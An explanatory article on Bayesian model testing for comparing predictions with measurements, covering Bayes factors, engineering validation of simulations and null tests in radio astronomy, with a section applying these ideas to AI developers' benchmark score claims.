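# Bayesian Model Testing for Comparing Predictions with Measurements, and Its Use on AI Developers' Evaluation Claims

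## Predictions, measurements and Bayes factors

Bayesian model testing is a set of statistical methods for judging how well a prediction agrees with a measurement. An engineer's prediction of how a bridge or an aquifer will behave almost never matches the measurement exactly, because instruments are noisy and models are approximate. The methods summarize the mismatch in a single number, the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the prediction is right than if it is wrong in some stated way. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys developed the approach in the first half of the twentieth century to test scientific theories, and engineers later adopted it to test computer simulations.

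A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence. Suppose a company announces that its new model answers 86% of the questions on a test correctly, and an outside group runs the same test and gets 84%. Do the two results agree?

### Checking a model against the world

Engineers usually define validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended use" (Ling and Mahadevan, 2012, *Quantitative model validation techniques*). A model is therefore valid only for particular uses. For example, an airflow simulation that is off by 5% may be fine for choosing a fan but too inaccurate for certifying a wing.

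Verification checks that the code does what its designers meant it to do. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) quotes the engineer Patrick Roache, who described verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Calibration adjusts uncertain values inside the model, such as a reaction rate, until the output fits some data. That fit does not test the model, since a model tuned to last year's readings will reproduce them. Validation therefore needs data that was not used for calibration, a rule stated in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

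People often validate a model by plotting its curve and the measured points on the same axes and comparing them by eye. Mohammadi (2021), in *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks*, objects that a plot doesn't quantify the agreement, tends to leave out part of the uncertainty, and cannot show whether the model suits its purpose. He adds that a mismatch can also arise because the experimenters described their set-up badly or measured poorly.

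### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take two rival hypotheses. Under $H_0$ the prediction is right; under $H_1$ it is wrong in some stated way. Each has a prior probability, the probability that a person gives it before seeing any data. Then data $D$ arrive, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each:

$$P(H_0\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H_0)\,P(H_0)}{P(D)},\qquad P(H_1\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(D)}.$$

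Divide the left equation by the right one. The term $P(D)$ cancels, leaving

$$\frac{P(H_0\mid D)}{P(H_1\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_0)}{P(D\mid H_1)}\times\frac{P(H_0)}{P(H_1)}.$$

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. When the claim is in the numerator, a Bayes factor above 1 favours the claim and one below 1 favours the alternative. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys derived this form of the rule in 1921, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015).

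The split is useful because it separates what the data contribute from what a reader believed beforehand. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard review, points out that the multiplication is the same whatever the prior odds were. A Bayes factor of 10 takes a reader who starts at even odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A sceptic who gave the claim one chance in ten starts at odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 10 to 9, or 53%. The two can agree on how strongly the data support the claim while still disagreeing on how probable it is.

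The calculation is simplest when both hypotheses predict a single number. Trotta (2018), in *ICIC Data Analysis and Statistics Summer School*, sets his students the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.74 arcseconds, and Newtonian gravity predicted half that. Arthur Eddington's team measured 1.61 ± 0.40. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Bayes factor for Einstein over Newton is

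$$\exp\left[\frac{(1.61-0.87)^2-(1.61-1.74)^2}{2\times 0.40^2}\right]\approx 5.$$

A second team, under Andrew Crommelin, measured 1.98 ± 0.16, and the same formula gives a Bayes factor of about ten billion in favour of Einstein's theory. Trotta tells his students not to believe this figure. The Newtonian value lies nearly seven standard errors from Crommelin's result, and no real instrument's errors follow the bell curve that far out. Even a reliable factor of ten billion would show only that Einstein's theory did far better than the Newtonian one, not that it was correct.

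### Why vague hypotheses lose

Neither theory of gravity had anything left to adjust. Most hypotheses do. "This coin is biased" leaves open how biased it is, and so gives no probability for the data until someone states which biases are possible and how likely each one is. The probability of the data is then an average over the possible values $\theta$, weighted by their prior $\pi$:

$$P(D\mid H)=\int P(D\mid\theta,H)\,\pi(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta.$$

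Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) uses it to compare theories of reinfection in an influenza epidemic, and describes it as the probability that a given, unfitted model generates the observation. The model must be unfitted, meaning that nobody has tuned $\theta$ to the data first.

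Suppose we toss a coin ten times. Under $H_0$, the coin is fair. Under $H_1$, its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Averaging over those values gives each possible number of heads, from 0 to 10, a probability of 1/11.

| Heads in 10 tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if the bias could be anything | Bayes factor for fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 2.7 |
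| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.11 |

The vague hypothesis allows any number of heads, but gives each a probability of only about 9%. The fair-coin hypothesis puts most of its probability near five heads, so a count near five favours it and a count far from five is strong evidence against it. Even seven heads in ten slightly favours the fair coin over the vague hypothesis, although a coin with a 70% chance of heads would fit that result better.

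MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives the size of this penalty. The marginal likelihood is roughly the probability of the data at the best-fitting value multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is the width of the range of values still plausible after seeing the data divided by the width of the range allowed beforehand. Another of Trotta's exercises, in which a coin lands heads 140 times in 250 tosses, illustrates this. The data are 6.1 times as probable with a bias of 56%, chosen after seeing the tosses, as with a fair coin. But the biased-coin hypothesis originally allowed every value from 0 to 1, and the 250 tosses narrow that range to an effective width of about 0.079. Multiplying 6.1 by 0.079 gives 0.48, the same as the exact calculation, so the data favour the fair coin by about 2 to 1.

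In another of MacKay's examples, two rules fit the data equally well. The sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 follows the rule "add 4", but it also follows a cubic formula with awkward fractions for coefficients. MacKay lets the first rule start at any whole number from −50 to 50 and add any whole number in that range, and gives the cubic's fractions similar freedom. The marginal likelihoods are 0.0001 for the simple rule and 0.0000000000025 for the cubic, a ratio of forty million to one. The cubic's is lower because its probability is spread over a vast number of other sequences it could have produced. The exact ratio depends on the ranges MacKay chose, as a Bayes factor always depends on the prior inside each hypothesis, but the direction of the penalty does not. Nobody has to add a preference for simple theories separately. *It's all in your head* (2026) traces this idea through the literature and treats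 the existence of an "automatic" Occam's razor as well established.

Kass and Raftery also interpret the Bayes factor as a comparison of forecasts, which suits engineers better than asking which hypothesis is true. Its logarithm is the difference between the two hypotheses' scores for predicting the observations one after another. This interpretation is useful for simulations because it doesn't require either hypothesis to be exactly true, and no simulation is exactly true.

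### How large is large?

Jeffreys assigned verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor. The scale below is Kass and Raftery's simplified version of his, with the first boundary rounded from 3.2 to 3.

| Bayes factor | Jeffreys' description | Probability of the claim, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | not worth more than a bare mention | 50% to 75% |
| 3 to 10 | substantial | 75% to 91% |
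| 10 to 100 | strong | 91% to 99% |
| above 100 | decisive | above 99% |

The last column uses the formula $B/(1+B)$, which Ling and Mahadevan give for a Bayes factor $B$ and even prior odds. If $B$ is below 1, its reciprocal can be looked up in the table as evidence for the alternative.

The scale is a convention. Kass and Raftery call it a rough descriptive statement and propose their own, with boundaries at 3, 20 and 150. A Bayes factor of 15 is "strong" on Jeffreys' scale but only "positive" on theirs. They also mention forensic scientist Ian Evett's argument that a criminal conviction on forensic evidence alone should require posterior odds of at least 1,000. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) compares several such scales and concludes that no objective one exists yet. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for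 Jeffreys' boundaries and criticizes the later revisions for not settling whether equal Bayes factors from two very different problems mean equally strong evidence. The adjective therefore adds little, and a result should always include the Bayes factor itself.

### What a p-value leaves out

Most published comparisons of a prediction with a measurement use a p-value instead of a Bayes factor. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. People tend to conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that the prediction and measurement agree, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

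Suppose one person tosses a coin 10 times and gets 7 heads, and another tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 515. The two-sided p-values for a fair coin are 0.34 and 0.36, so neither result is significant. Against the same vague alternative as before, the Bayes factors in favor of a fair coin are 1.3 and 16. The ten tosses are therefore almost no evidence either way, while the thousand tosses are strong evidence, on Jeffreys' scale, that the coin is fair. Reporting only "p > 0.05" hides this difference.

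Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing for the American Statistical Association in *The ASA Statement on p values*, explain that a high p-value does not by itself support the hypothesis under test, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. Kass and Raftery describe biologists who faced this problem. Their theory of DNA repair in a strain of *E. coli* predicted equal mutation rates in two cell lines. They measured nearly equal rates, and a standard test did not reject equality. The result seemed to support the theory, but the test could not measure how strongly.

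The reverse mistake is possible too. Trotta's 140 heads in 250 tosses give a one-sided p-value of 0.033, which many journals would accept as a significant departure from fairness, but the Bayes factor leans toward fairness. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor requires a second hypothesis. This alternative supplies the extra information, but it also causes most of the disputes because someone has to specify it.

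### A developer's claim as a prediction

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage marked correct. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Safety tests are similar, but their scores are often failure rates, such as how often a model goes along with a harmful request.

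A model's score depends partly on the test set-up, which includes the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the grader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that it varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on GPQA Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, though repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. It also reports results from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming tasks, where changing only the agent software (the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands) moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent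 practices for such tests "are only beginning to emerge".

A developer's claim is a score that a company publishes for its own system, and an independent measurement is a score that someone else obtains by testing the same system. Epoch AI has compared the two on GPQA Diamond for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch AI measured 67% with a standard error of 2.8 points. The eight p-values range from 0.32 to 0.95, and Epoch AI concludes that the reported scores do not differ significantly from its own. That conclusion fits the test results, but they do not show whether these comparisons resemble the ten tosses or the thousand.

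The claimed and measured scores sometimes differ more. Anthropic claimed 65% on the same benchmark for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings, which developers often do not report. Mohammadi's warning about badly described experiments also applies here.

A developer's claim resembles a simulation's prediction because it gives a number that others can check and may find wrong. The engineers' distinctions also apply. A bug in the grading program is a failure of verification. A model that has seen the benchmark's questions in training has in effect been calibrated on the validation data, so its high score proves as little as a tuned simulation's good fit. NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its questions from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS's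 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Even perfect agreement between two GPQA Diamond scores, though, would validate only the reported number and would not show whether the benchmark measures anything a working chemist needs.

Many simulations return the same output every time they run on the same inputs, but a developer's score is itself a measurement with error, because the model may answer differently on a second run and the benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. If the 198 questions are a sample from a larger pool, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the choice of questions alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions,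 according to ExecutiveGov's summary. A claim could concern either kind of accuracy, and the amount of noise depends on which. When the developer and an outsider use the same 198 questions, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, so much of the 2.5-point error cancels when the scores are compared.

Developers also tend to state their claims as single numbers. A careful engineer states a predicted value with a distribution around it, so that every possible measurement has some probability under the model. A claim of "85.7%" alone doesn't specify how probable a measured 84.5% is, so the marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor can't be calculated. Whoever runs the test has to supply the missing distribution. They also have to supply the alternative hypothesis, because "the score is not 85.7%" doesn't specify how probable each other score is. They may also want to replace exact equality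 with an interval hypothesis, under which the two scores differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

The developer also wants the score to be high. Engineers want their simulations to pass too, but an AI company usually runs the test, chooses the set-up and decides which result to publish. These choices can inflate the score even if nobody reports a false figure. Suppose repeated runs of a benchmark scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a company runs it five times and publishes the best result. On average, the published score will be about 1.7 points too high. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that choosing what to present based on the results severely compromises any interpretation if readers don't know about the choice. A company could also have its model answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Epoch AI raised that possibility for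 its eight models and found no evidence of it. Still, a sensible alternative hypothesis for a claimed capability score should give more weight to true scores below the claim than to scores above it.

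## Testing a simulation against an experiment

The eclipse measurements were used to compare two theories, but an engineer who has built one simulation of a bridge usually has no alternative to compare it with. "The simulation is wrong" can't serve as the alternative because, like "this coin is biased", it is too vague to assign probabilities to the possible measurements.

### Building the missing hypothesis

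Ling and Mahadevan credit Ramesh Rebba and Mahadevan with two formulations that need only one simulation. Write $y_m$ for the predicted value and $y_D$ for the measured one. The equality formulation tests

$$H_0: y_m=y_D \quad\text{against}\quad H_1: y_m\neq y_D,$$

and the interval formulation tests

$$H_0: |y_m-y_D|<\epsilon \quad\text{against}\quad H_1: |y_m-y_D|>\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Rebba and Mahadevan (2008), in *Computational methods for model reliability assessment*, found interval testing more useful in practice than testing for an exact value.

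As written, neither formulation yields a Bayes factor: the alternatives are still vague, and instrument noise would spoil exact equality even for a perfect simulation. Ling and Mahadevan therefore state their hypotheses about the true quantity $y$ instead of the reading. Their equality hypothesis is that the simulation's predicted distribution, $\pi_0(y)$, is the true distribution of $y$. Under the alternative, $y$ follows some other distribution, $\pi_1(y)$. If the engineer has no further information, they make $\pi_1$ uniform, so that every value in some bounded range is equally likely. The Bayes factor is then

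$$B=\frac{\int p(y_D\mid y)\,\pi_0(y)\,dy}{\int p(y_D\mid y)\,\pi_1(y)\,dy},$$

where $p(y_D\mid y)$ describes the instrument's error, that is, how probable a reading of $y_D$ is when the true value is $y$.

Suppose a simulation predicts a damping coefficient, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away, of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Physics limits the coefficient to values between 0 and 1, and a very accurate instrument reads 0.23. At 0.23, the predicted bell curve has a probability density of 6.5 and the uniform alternative has a density of 1, so the Bayes factor $B$ is 6.5. If the prior odds are even, the simulation's posterior probability is $B/(1+B)$, or 87%. A reading of 0.25 would give a Bayes factor of 0.88, slightly against the simulation.

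These figures depend heavily on the range of the alternative. If that range were 0 to 10, the reading of 0.23 would give a Bayes factor of 65 instead of 6.5, even though the prediction and the measurement would be the same. For this reason, Ling and Mahadevan warn that the bounds need to be chosen carefully.

The result also depends on the uncertainty that the modeller states. With a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.02, the reading of 0.25 would favour the simulation by 3.5 to 1. But the larger standard deviation would reduce the Bayes factor for a reading of exactly 0.20 from 20 to 4.

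The interval version works with the true mean $\mu$ and the predicted mean $\mu_m$. Under $H_0$, $\mu$ is equally likely to lie anywhere within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_m$. Under $H_1$, it is equally likely to lie anywhere else between the physical limits $\mu_l$ and $\mu_u$. Each likelihood is an average over the values allowed:

$$P(y_D\mid H_0)=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_{\mu_m-\epsilon}^{\mu_m+\epsilon}p(y_D\mid\mu)\,d\mu,\qquad P(y_D\mid H_1)=\frac{1}{\mu_u-\mu_l-2\epsilon}\int_{\text{elsewhere}}p(y_D\mid\mu)\,d\mu.$$

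Ling and Mahadevan put a similar interval on the standard deviation, so a simulation can also fail by predicting the wrong amount of scatter. If we leave out that interval and use a tolerance of 0.025, the reading of 0.23 gives a Bayes factor of 12.6 and the reading of 0.25 gives 2.2. The reading of 0.25 therefore favours agreement within the tolerance, although it counts slightly against exact equality.

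When the experimenters did not record every input, such as the exact thickness of a part, Ling and Mahadevan give the missing input a probability distribution, run the simulation across it, and use the resulting spread of predictions. This usually widens the prediction, so a given mismatch is weaker evidence about the simulation's accuracy. An outsider who tests an AI model without knowing the developer's test set-up has much the same problem.

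With several independent measurements, the Bayes factors multiply, or equivalently their logarithms add:

$$B=\prod_{i=1}^{N}B_i,\qquad \log B=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log B_i.$$

Two readings of 0.23 with independent errors would give a Bayes factor of 42. But if the second came from a sensor that shared the first one's errors, it would add little, and the correct Bayes factor would be nearer 6.5. Rebba and Mahadevan (2006), in *Validation of models with multivariate output*, developed combined measures for correlated quantities because comparing each quantity separately can lead to conflicting conclusions.

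### How the Bayes factor relates to the p-value

The uniform alternative assigns the same density to every reading in its range. The equality Bayes factor therefore varies only with how well the reading fits the prediction, which is also what a p-value measures. Ling and Mahadevan derive an exact conversion for a normally distributed prediction. For a single reading with negligible instrument error it reduces to

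$$B=\frac{C}{\sigma_m}\,\phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p/2)\right).$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the prediction and $C$ is the width of the alternative's range. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the two-sided p-value into a number of standard deviations, and $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point.

In the damping example $C/\sigma_m$ is 50, so a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 2.9 in favour of the simulation. Many journals would call this result a significant mismatch, but here it is weak evidence for a match. If the engineer had confined the alternative to a range 0.2 wide, the same p-value would correspond to a Bayes factor of 0.58, which is evidence against the simulation. The two measures rank readings in the same order as long as $C$ and $\sigma_m$ stay fixed, but no single conversion between them holds across problems.

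A fixed cut-off for the Bayes factor doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms either. In *A frequentist two-sample test based on Bayesian model selection*, Berkes and Fiser (2011) repeatedly drew two samples from the same distribution and calculated the Bayes factor in favour of a difference. With three values in each sample, keeping false alarms at 5% required a cut-off of 19.8, meaning that the data had to be 19.8 times as probable under a difference as under equality. With 100 values in each sample, the required cut-off was 7.7. These figures depend on the paper's priors, which narrow as the samples grow, so they don't show which cut-off to use for a simulation.

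### Errors that all point the same way

Multiplying Bayes factors can hide a consistent error. Suppose that 35 readings each fall one standard deviation below the prediction. Each reading is unremarkable on its own, with a p-value of 0.32 and, using the damping example's range, a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of the simulation. Multiplying the 35 factors gives about $10^{38}$ in favour of the simulation, even though 35 independent readings would almost never all fall on the same side of the prediction if the simulation were right.

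The product is so large because the alternative is a poor one. Under it, the simulation makes an independent error at every reading, whereas a real fault often shifts every prediction in the same direction. If the alternative is instead that all 35 readings share one unknown offset, equally likely to be anywhere within five standard deviations of zero, the same data favour it over the simulation by about 1.7 million to 1.

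Ling and Mahadevan call such a shift directional bias and look for it with two interval tests. One tests whether the predicted mean is at most slightly too low, $-\epsilon\le\mu_m-\mu\le 0$, and the other whether it is at most slightly too high, $0\le\mu_m-\mu\le\epsilon$. The simulation has to pass both. If its predictions are consistently too high, the readings will fit the first hypothesis badly, and the simulation will fail that test more often.

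Similarly, if an AI developer's claims slightly exceed the independent measurements on every benchmark, each claim might pass its own comparison even though the overall pattern would be hard to attribute to chance.

### A damping model for microscopic switches

Ling and Mahadevan try these methods on a type of microelectromechanical switch, a device in which a nickel membrane one to three micrometres thick moves towards an electrode. Gas in the gap damps the membrane's motion, which strongly affects how long the switch lasts. Calculating the damping from the equations of fluid flow is slow, so the researchers solved the equations for a few cases and fitted a polynomial that predicts the damping coefficient from the membrane's thickness, the height of the gap and the frequency of vibration. They built one polynomial for each of four gas pressures. They test these approximations and note that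 a valid approximation would not guarantee that the fluid model is valid.

The 140 readings came from seven devices, each tested five times at each pressure. Because the inputs differed slightly every time, each reading had its own prediction. For the interval tests, Ling and Mahadevan chose illustrative tolerances of 0.025 on the mean and 0.005 on the standard deviation. A reading failed the ordinary significance test if its p-value was below 0.05, and failed the Bayesian tests if its Bayes factor was below 1.

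They also computed a reliability metric, which is the probability that the prediction and the measurement differ by less than the tolerance. The Bayesian Validation Metric, a later proposal, treats most measures of agreement like this one as cases of one formula. A paired version of the reliability metric checks each direction separately, as the paired interval tests do.

| Gas pressure | Significance test | Equality Bayes factor | Paired interval Bayes factors | Reliability | Paired reliability |
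|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8 kPa | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 28.7 kPa | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 43.6 kPa | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 66.7 kPa | 20 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

*Failures out of 35 readings at each pressure, from Ling and Mahadevan.*

Every method finds better agreement at the two middle pressures than at the highest. The reliability column exactly matches the significance test because Ling and Mahadevan chose the reliability cut-off to correspond to a p-value of 0.05. The equality test would also match if they required a Bayes factor of 2.88 instead of 1. It is more lenient because, by the conversion formula, a cut-off of 1 corresponds here to a p-value of roughly 0.015.

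The methods differ most at the lowest pressure, where the mean predictions were always higher than the measurements. The equality test gives five failures there, no more than at 28.7 kPa, where the predictions showed no such pattern. The paired interval tests give ten. Ling and Mahadevan conclude that paired tests detect directional bias, but the count alone is weak support for this because the ordinary significance test also gives ten.

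Combining all 35 readings gives better support. The overall Bayes factors, which appear to be logarithms, were 3.1 for "slightly too low" and 63.9 for "slightly too high". At the highest pressure they were 44.1 for "slightly too low" and 1.4 for "slightly too high", which suggests that those predictions tended to be too low. However, the 35 readings at each pressure came from only seven devices. If the polynomial was wrong for one device, it was probably wrong in all five of that device's tests, so multiplying the factors may overstate the evidence.

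A further method, the area metric, is based on where each reading falls within its predicted distribution. If the predictions are right, about a tenth of the readings should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. The metric measures how far the readings depart from this even spread. It ranks the lowest pressure as the worst of the four, whereas every failure count in the table ranks the highest pressure as the worst. Whether a consistent small error is worse than occasional large ones depends on what the engineer wants to use the model for.

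Failure counts and overall Bayes factors can also conflict. In the earlier damping example, a reading that exactly matches the prediction multiplies the overall Bayes factor by 20, but one five standard deviations away divides it by more than 13,000, canceling about three exact matches. A failure count gives that reading the same weight as one that barely fails.

Gray and Patelli (2019), in *Towards a Bayesian framework for model validation*, base their entire method on such counts, so they do not need to specify an alternative hypothesis. The engineer sets a tolerance and records whether the simulation passes at each test point. With a uniform prior on the simulation's pass rate, $k$ passes in $n$ tests give an expected pass rate of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. In their invented example, the simulation fails at two of 20 points, so the expected rate is 19/22, or 86%. Both failures lie within the simulation's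 stated uncertainty, and Gray and Patelli leave open whether they should count as failures. They also consider it a shortcoming that the method weights every point equally.

### Calibrated and uncalibrated versions of a reactor code

An engineer may still need a prediction when the test has not settled whether the simulation is right. Ling and Mahadevan suggest averaging the predictions made under $H_0$ and $H_1$, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Xie, Alsafadi and Wu (2021), in *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations*, applied this idea to TRACE, a code that simulates the flow of water and steam in nuclear reactors. They found their rival hypothesis close to home, by comparing TRACE after calibration with TRACE before it. Their combined prediction is

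$$\bar y=\frac{B}{B+1}\,y_{\text{calibrated}}+\frac{1}{B+1}\,y_{\text{uncalibrated}}.$$

The data came from tests on full-scale copies of a reactor's fuel assemblies, built with electrically heated rods. X-ray instruments measured the void fraction, the share of the coolant's volume that is steam, at four heights. Xie and colleagues had earlier used tests on one assembly, 4101, to calibrate five multipliers in TRACE that scale quantities such as heat transfer and drag. Before calibration, each multiplier could be anything from 0 to 5.

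They calibrated the code twice, once with an extra term for errors in TRACE itself and once without it. The multiplier for drag along the walls was 1.41 ± 0.18 with the extra term and 0.25 ± 0.12 without it. If TRACE has a fault and the fit has no separate term for it, the fit shifts the multipliers to compensate, and a reader can't tell this from the small error bars.

Next, Xie and colleagues used half the tests on each of three assemblies to calculate Bayes factors and the other half to check predictions. They had already used the data from one of these, assembly 4101, for calibration. For the version with the extra term, the Bayes factors in favour of the calibrated code ranged from 1.4 to 5.1 on assembly 4101 and from 0.45 to 1.9 on the two new assemblies. Reusing the calibration data therefore made the calibrated code look better than it was.

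| Assembly and height | Bayes factor for calibrated code | Error before calibration | Error after calibration | Error of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011, lowest | 1.91 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 0011, second | 0.45 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 0011, third | 1.07 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 0011, top | 1.28 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1071, lowest | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1071, second | 0.65 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
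| 1071, third | 1.26 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 1071, top | 1.55 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

*Results on the two new assemblies from Xie and colleagues, for the calibration with the extra term. Errors are in percentage points of void fraction.*

The Bayes factor favours the calibrated code in six of the eight rows, but calibration reduced the average error in only three. The two columns come from different halves of the tests, which may explain part of the mismatch. Another likely reason is that the uncalibrated predictions were extremely vague. A narrower prediction can give the measured value a higher probability even if its centre is further away, so a Bayes factor above 1 can come with a larger error.

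Xie and colleagues also average the Bayes factors across tests instead of multiplying them. This can reverse the conclusion, because factors of 0.1 and 3.7 have an average of 1.9 but a product of 0.37.

The weighted average had a smaller error than the uncalibrated code in four of the eight rows. Xie and colleagues say the gains in accuracy were small because TRACE already matched the data well. The benefit was clearer in the stated uncertainty, which was much narrower than the uncalibrated code's but not as narrow as the calibrated code's.

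### When the winning model is wrong

For a reactor engineer, the drag multiplier is a means to an end. In other experiments, scientists want to know the fitted quantity itself, and a fault that distorts it can produce a false discovery. A Bayes factor does little to prevent this, because the model it favors may fit the data well for the wrong reason.

*A general Bayesian model-validation framework based on null-test evidence ratios* (Sims, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in radio astronomy. Hydrogen in the early universe should have left a shallow dip in the radio spectrum of the sky, at wavelengths that were originally 21 centimetres. Other radio emission, called the foreground, is about 10,000 times stronger, so astronomers fit models of both together. An error of one part in 10,000 in the foreground model is as large as the dip, and the fit may change the dip model to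 compensate for it.

Benchmark scores carry a similar risk, because a claimed score and a measured one could agree closely even if both partly reflect the test set-up rather than the AI model's ability.

To see whether Bayes factors could catch such errors, Sims and colleagues simulated a spectrum with a dip 150 millikelvin deep (radio astronomers express brightness as a temperature) and random noise of 20 millikelvin. They then analysed it with three foreground models, which had seven, five and four adjustable parameters. They knew the seven-parameter model was right because they had used it to generate the data.

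Of the three combined models of dip and foreground, the five-parameter version scored highest, even though it got the dip wrong. The data were about five times as probable under it as under the correct seven-parameter version, so with equal prior probabilities it received 83% of the weight and the correct version 17%. The five-parameter version fitted the spectrum to within the noise, and having two fewer parameters gave it a smaller Occam penalty. Checking the residuals against the expected noise ruled out the four-parameter version but would not have revealed the five-parameter version's error.

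Their remedy is a null test. They take data that contain the foreground and noise but no dip, and calculate the Bayes factor for "dip plus foreground" over "foreground alone":

$$\ln B_{\text{null}}=\ln\frac{P(D_{\text{null}}\mid\text{dip}+\text{foreground})}{P(D_{\text{null}}\mid\text{foreground alone})}.$$

There is no dip in the data, so a positive value means the dip model is compensating for an error in the foreground model. Sims and colleagues exclude any foreground model that produces a positive value.

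| Foreground model | $\ln B$ for a dip, data with a dip | $\ln B$ for a dip, data without one | Depth of the dip found in data without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven parameters | 18.5 | −3.2 | consistent with zero |
| Five parameters | 523.5 | 184.6 | 381 ± 36 mK |
| Four parameters | 3,910.2 | 2,997.2 | 998 ± 2 mK |

The second column shows how misleading a large Bayes factor can be. All three analyses give decisive evidence for a dip, and the evidence looks strongest with the worst foreground model. This four-parameter model fits so badly that adding almost any flexible curve greatly improves the fit. On the data without a dip, the same analysis still produces a false dip nearly seven times as deep as the real one in the other data set, with a tiny error bar.

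Only the seven-parameter model passes the null test, where the data favour "no dip" by about 25 to 1. With the other two models excluded, the analysis recovers the true dip. Sims and colleagues also tried a foreground model with one unnecessary parameter. It passed the null test and recovered the dip about as well as the seven-parameter model. In the ordinary comparison, however, the data were about 40 times as probable under the faulty five-parameter model as under the model with the unnecessary parameter.

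The demonstration tested the method under favourable conditions. Sims and colleagues knew the correct shape of the dip, one of their candidate models had generated the data, and their null data contained exactly the same foreground as the main data. Real observers may be unable to record the foreground without the dip, and would then have to simulate it. A faulty model can pass the null test and still distort the result if the simulation lacks some feature of the real foreground. If the simulation contains features that the real foreground lacks, adequate models may fail, leaving only needlessly complicated ones and a less precise estimate of the dip. Sims and colleagues suggest simulating many plausible foregrounds and, as the cautious option, discarding any model that fails on even one.

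## The Bayesian Validation Metric and its claim to unify tests of agreement

When Ling and Mahadevan tried different methods on microscopic switches, they found between 5 and 20 failures in the same 35 readings at the lowest gas pressure, depending on the method. An engineer who wanted the simulation to pass could report only the 5. Vanslette, Tohme and Youcef-Toumi (2019) point out in *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* that engineers have no rule for choosing a method, so some may be tempted to pick the one that gives the most favourable result.

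The Bayesian Validation Metric is a formula for the probability that a prediction and a measurement agree. The researchers who proposed it, in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in March 2020, argue that all the standard tests of agreement are special cases of it.

### Four inputs and one formula

The user of the metric supplies four inputs:

- The comparison values are the predicted quantity $\hat z$ and the measured quantity $z$. They can be single numbers, averages, whole curves or even pieces of text.
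- The probability distributions describe how uncertain each comparison value is.
- The comparison function $f(\hat z,z)$ measures how far apart the two values are, for example by their absolute difference.
- The agreement function $B$ is a yes-or-no rule applied to $f$, such as "the difference is less than 0.025".

If both values were known exactly, the rule would settle the matter. Write $\Theta(B)$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the rule is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. When the values are uncertain, the probability of agreement $A$ between the model $M$ and the data $D$ is the total probability of all the pairs that satisfy the rule:

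$$p(A\mid M,D)=\int\!\!\int \Theta\big(B(\hat z,z)\big)\,\rho(\hat z,z\mid M,D)\,d\hat z\,dz.$$

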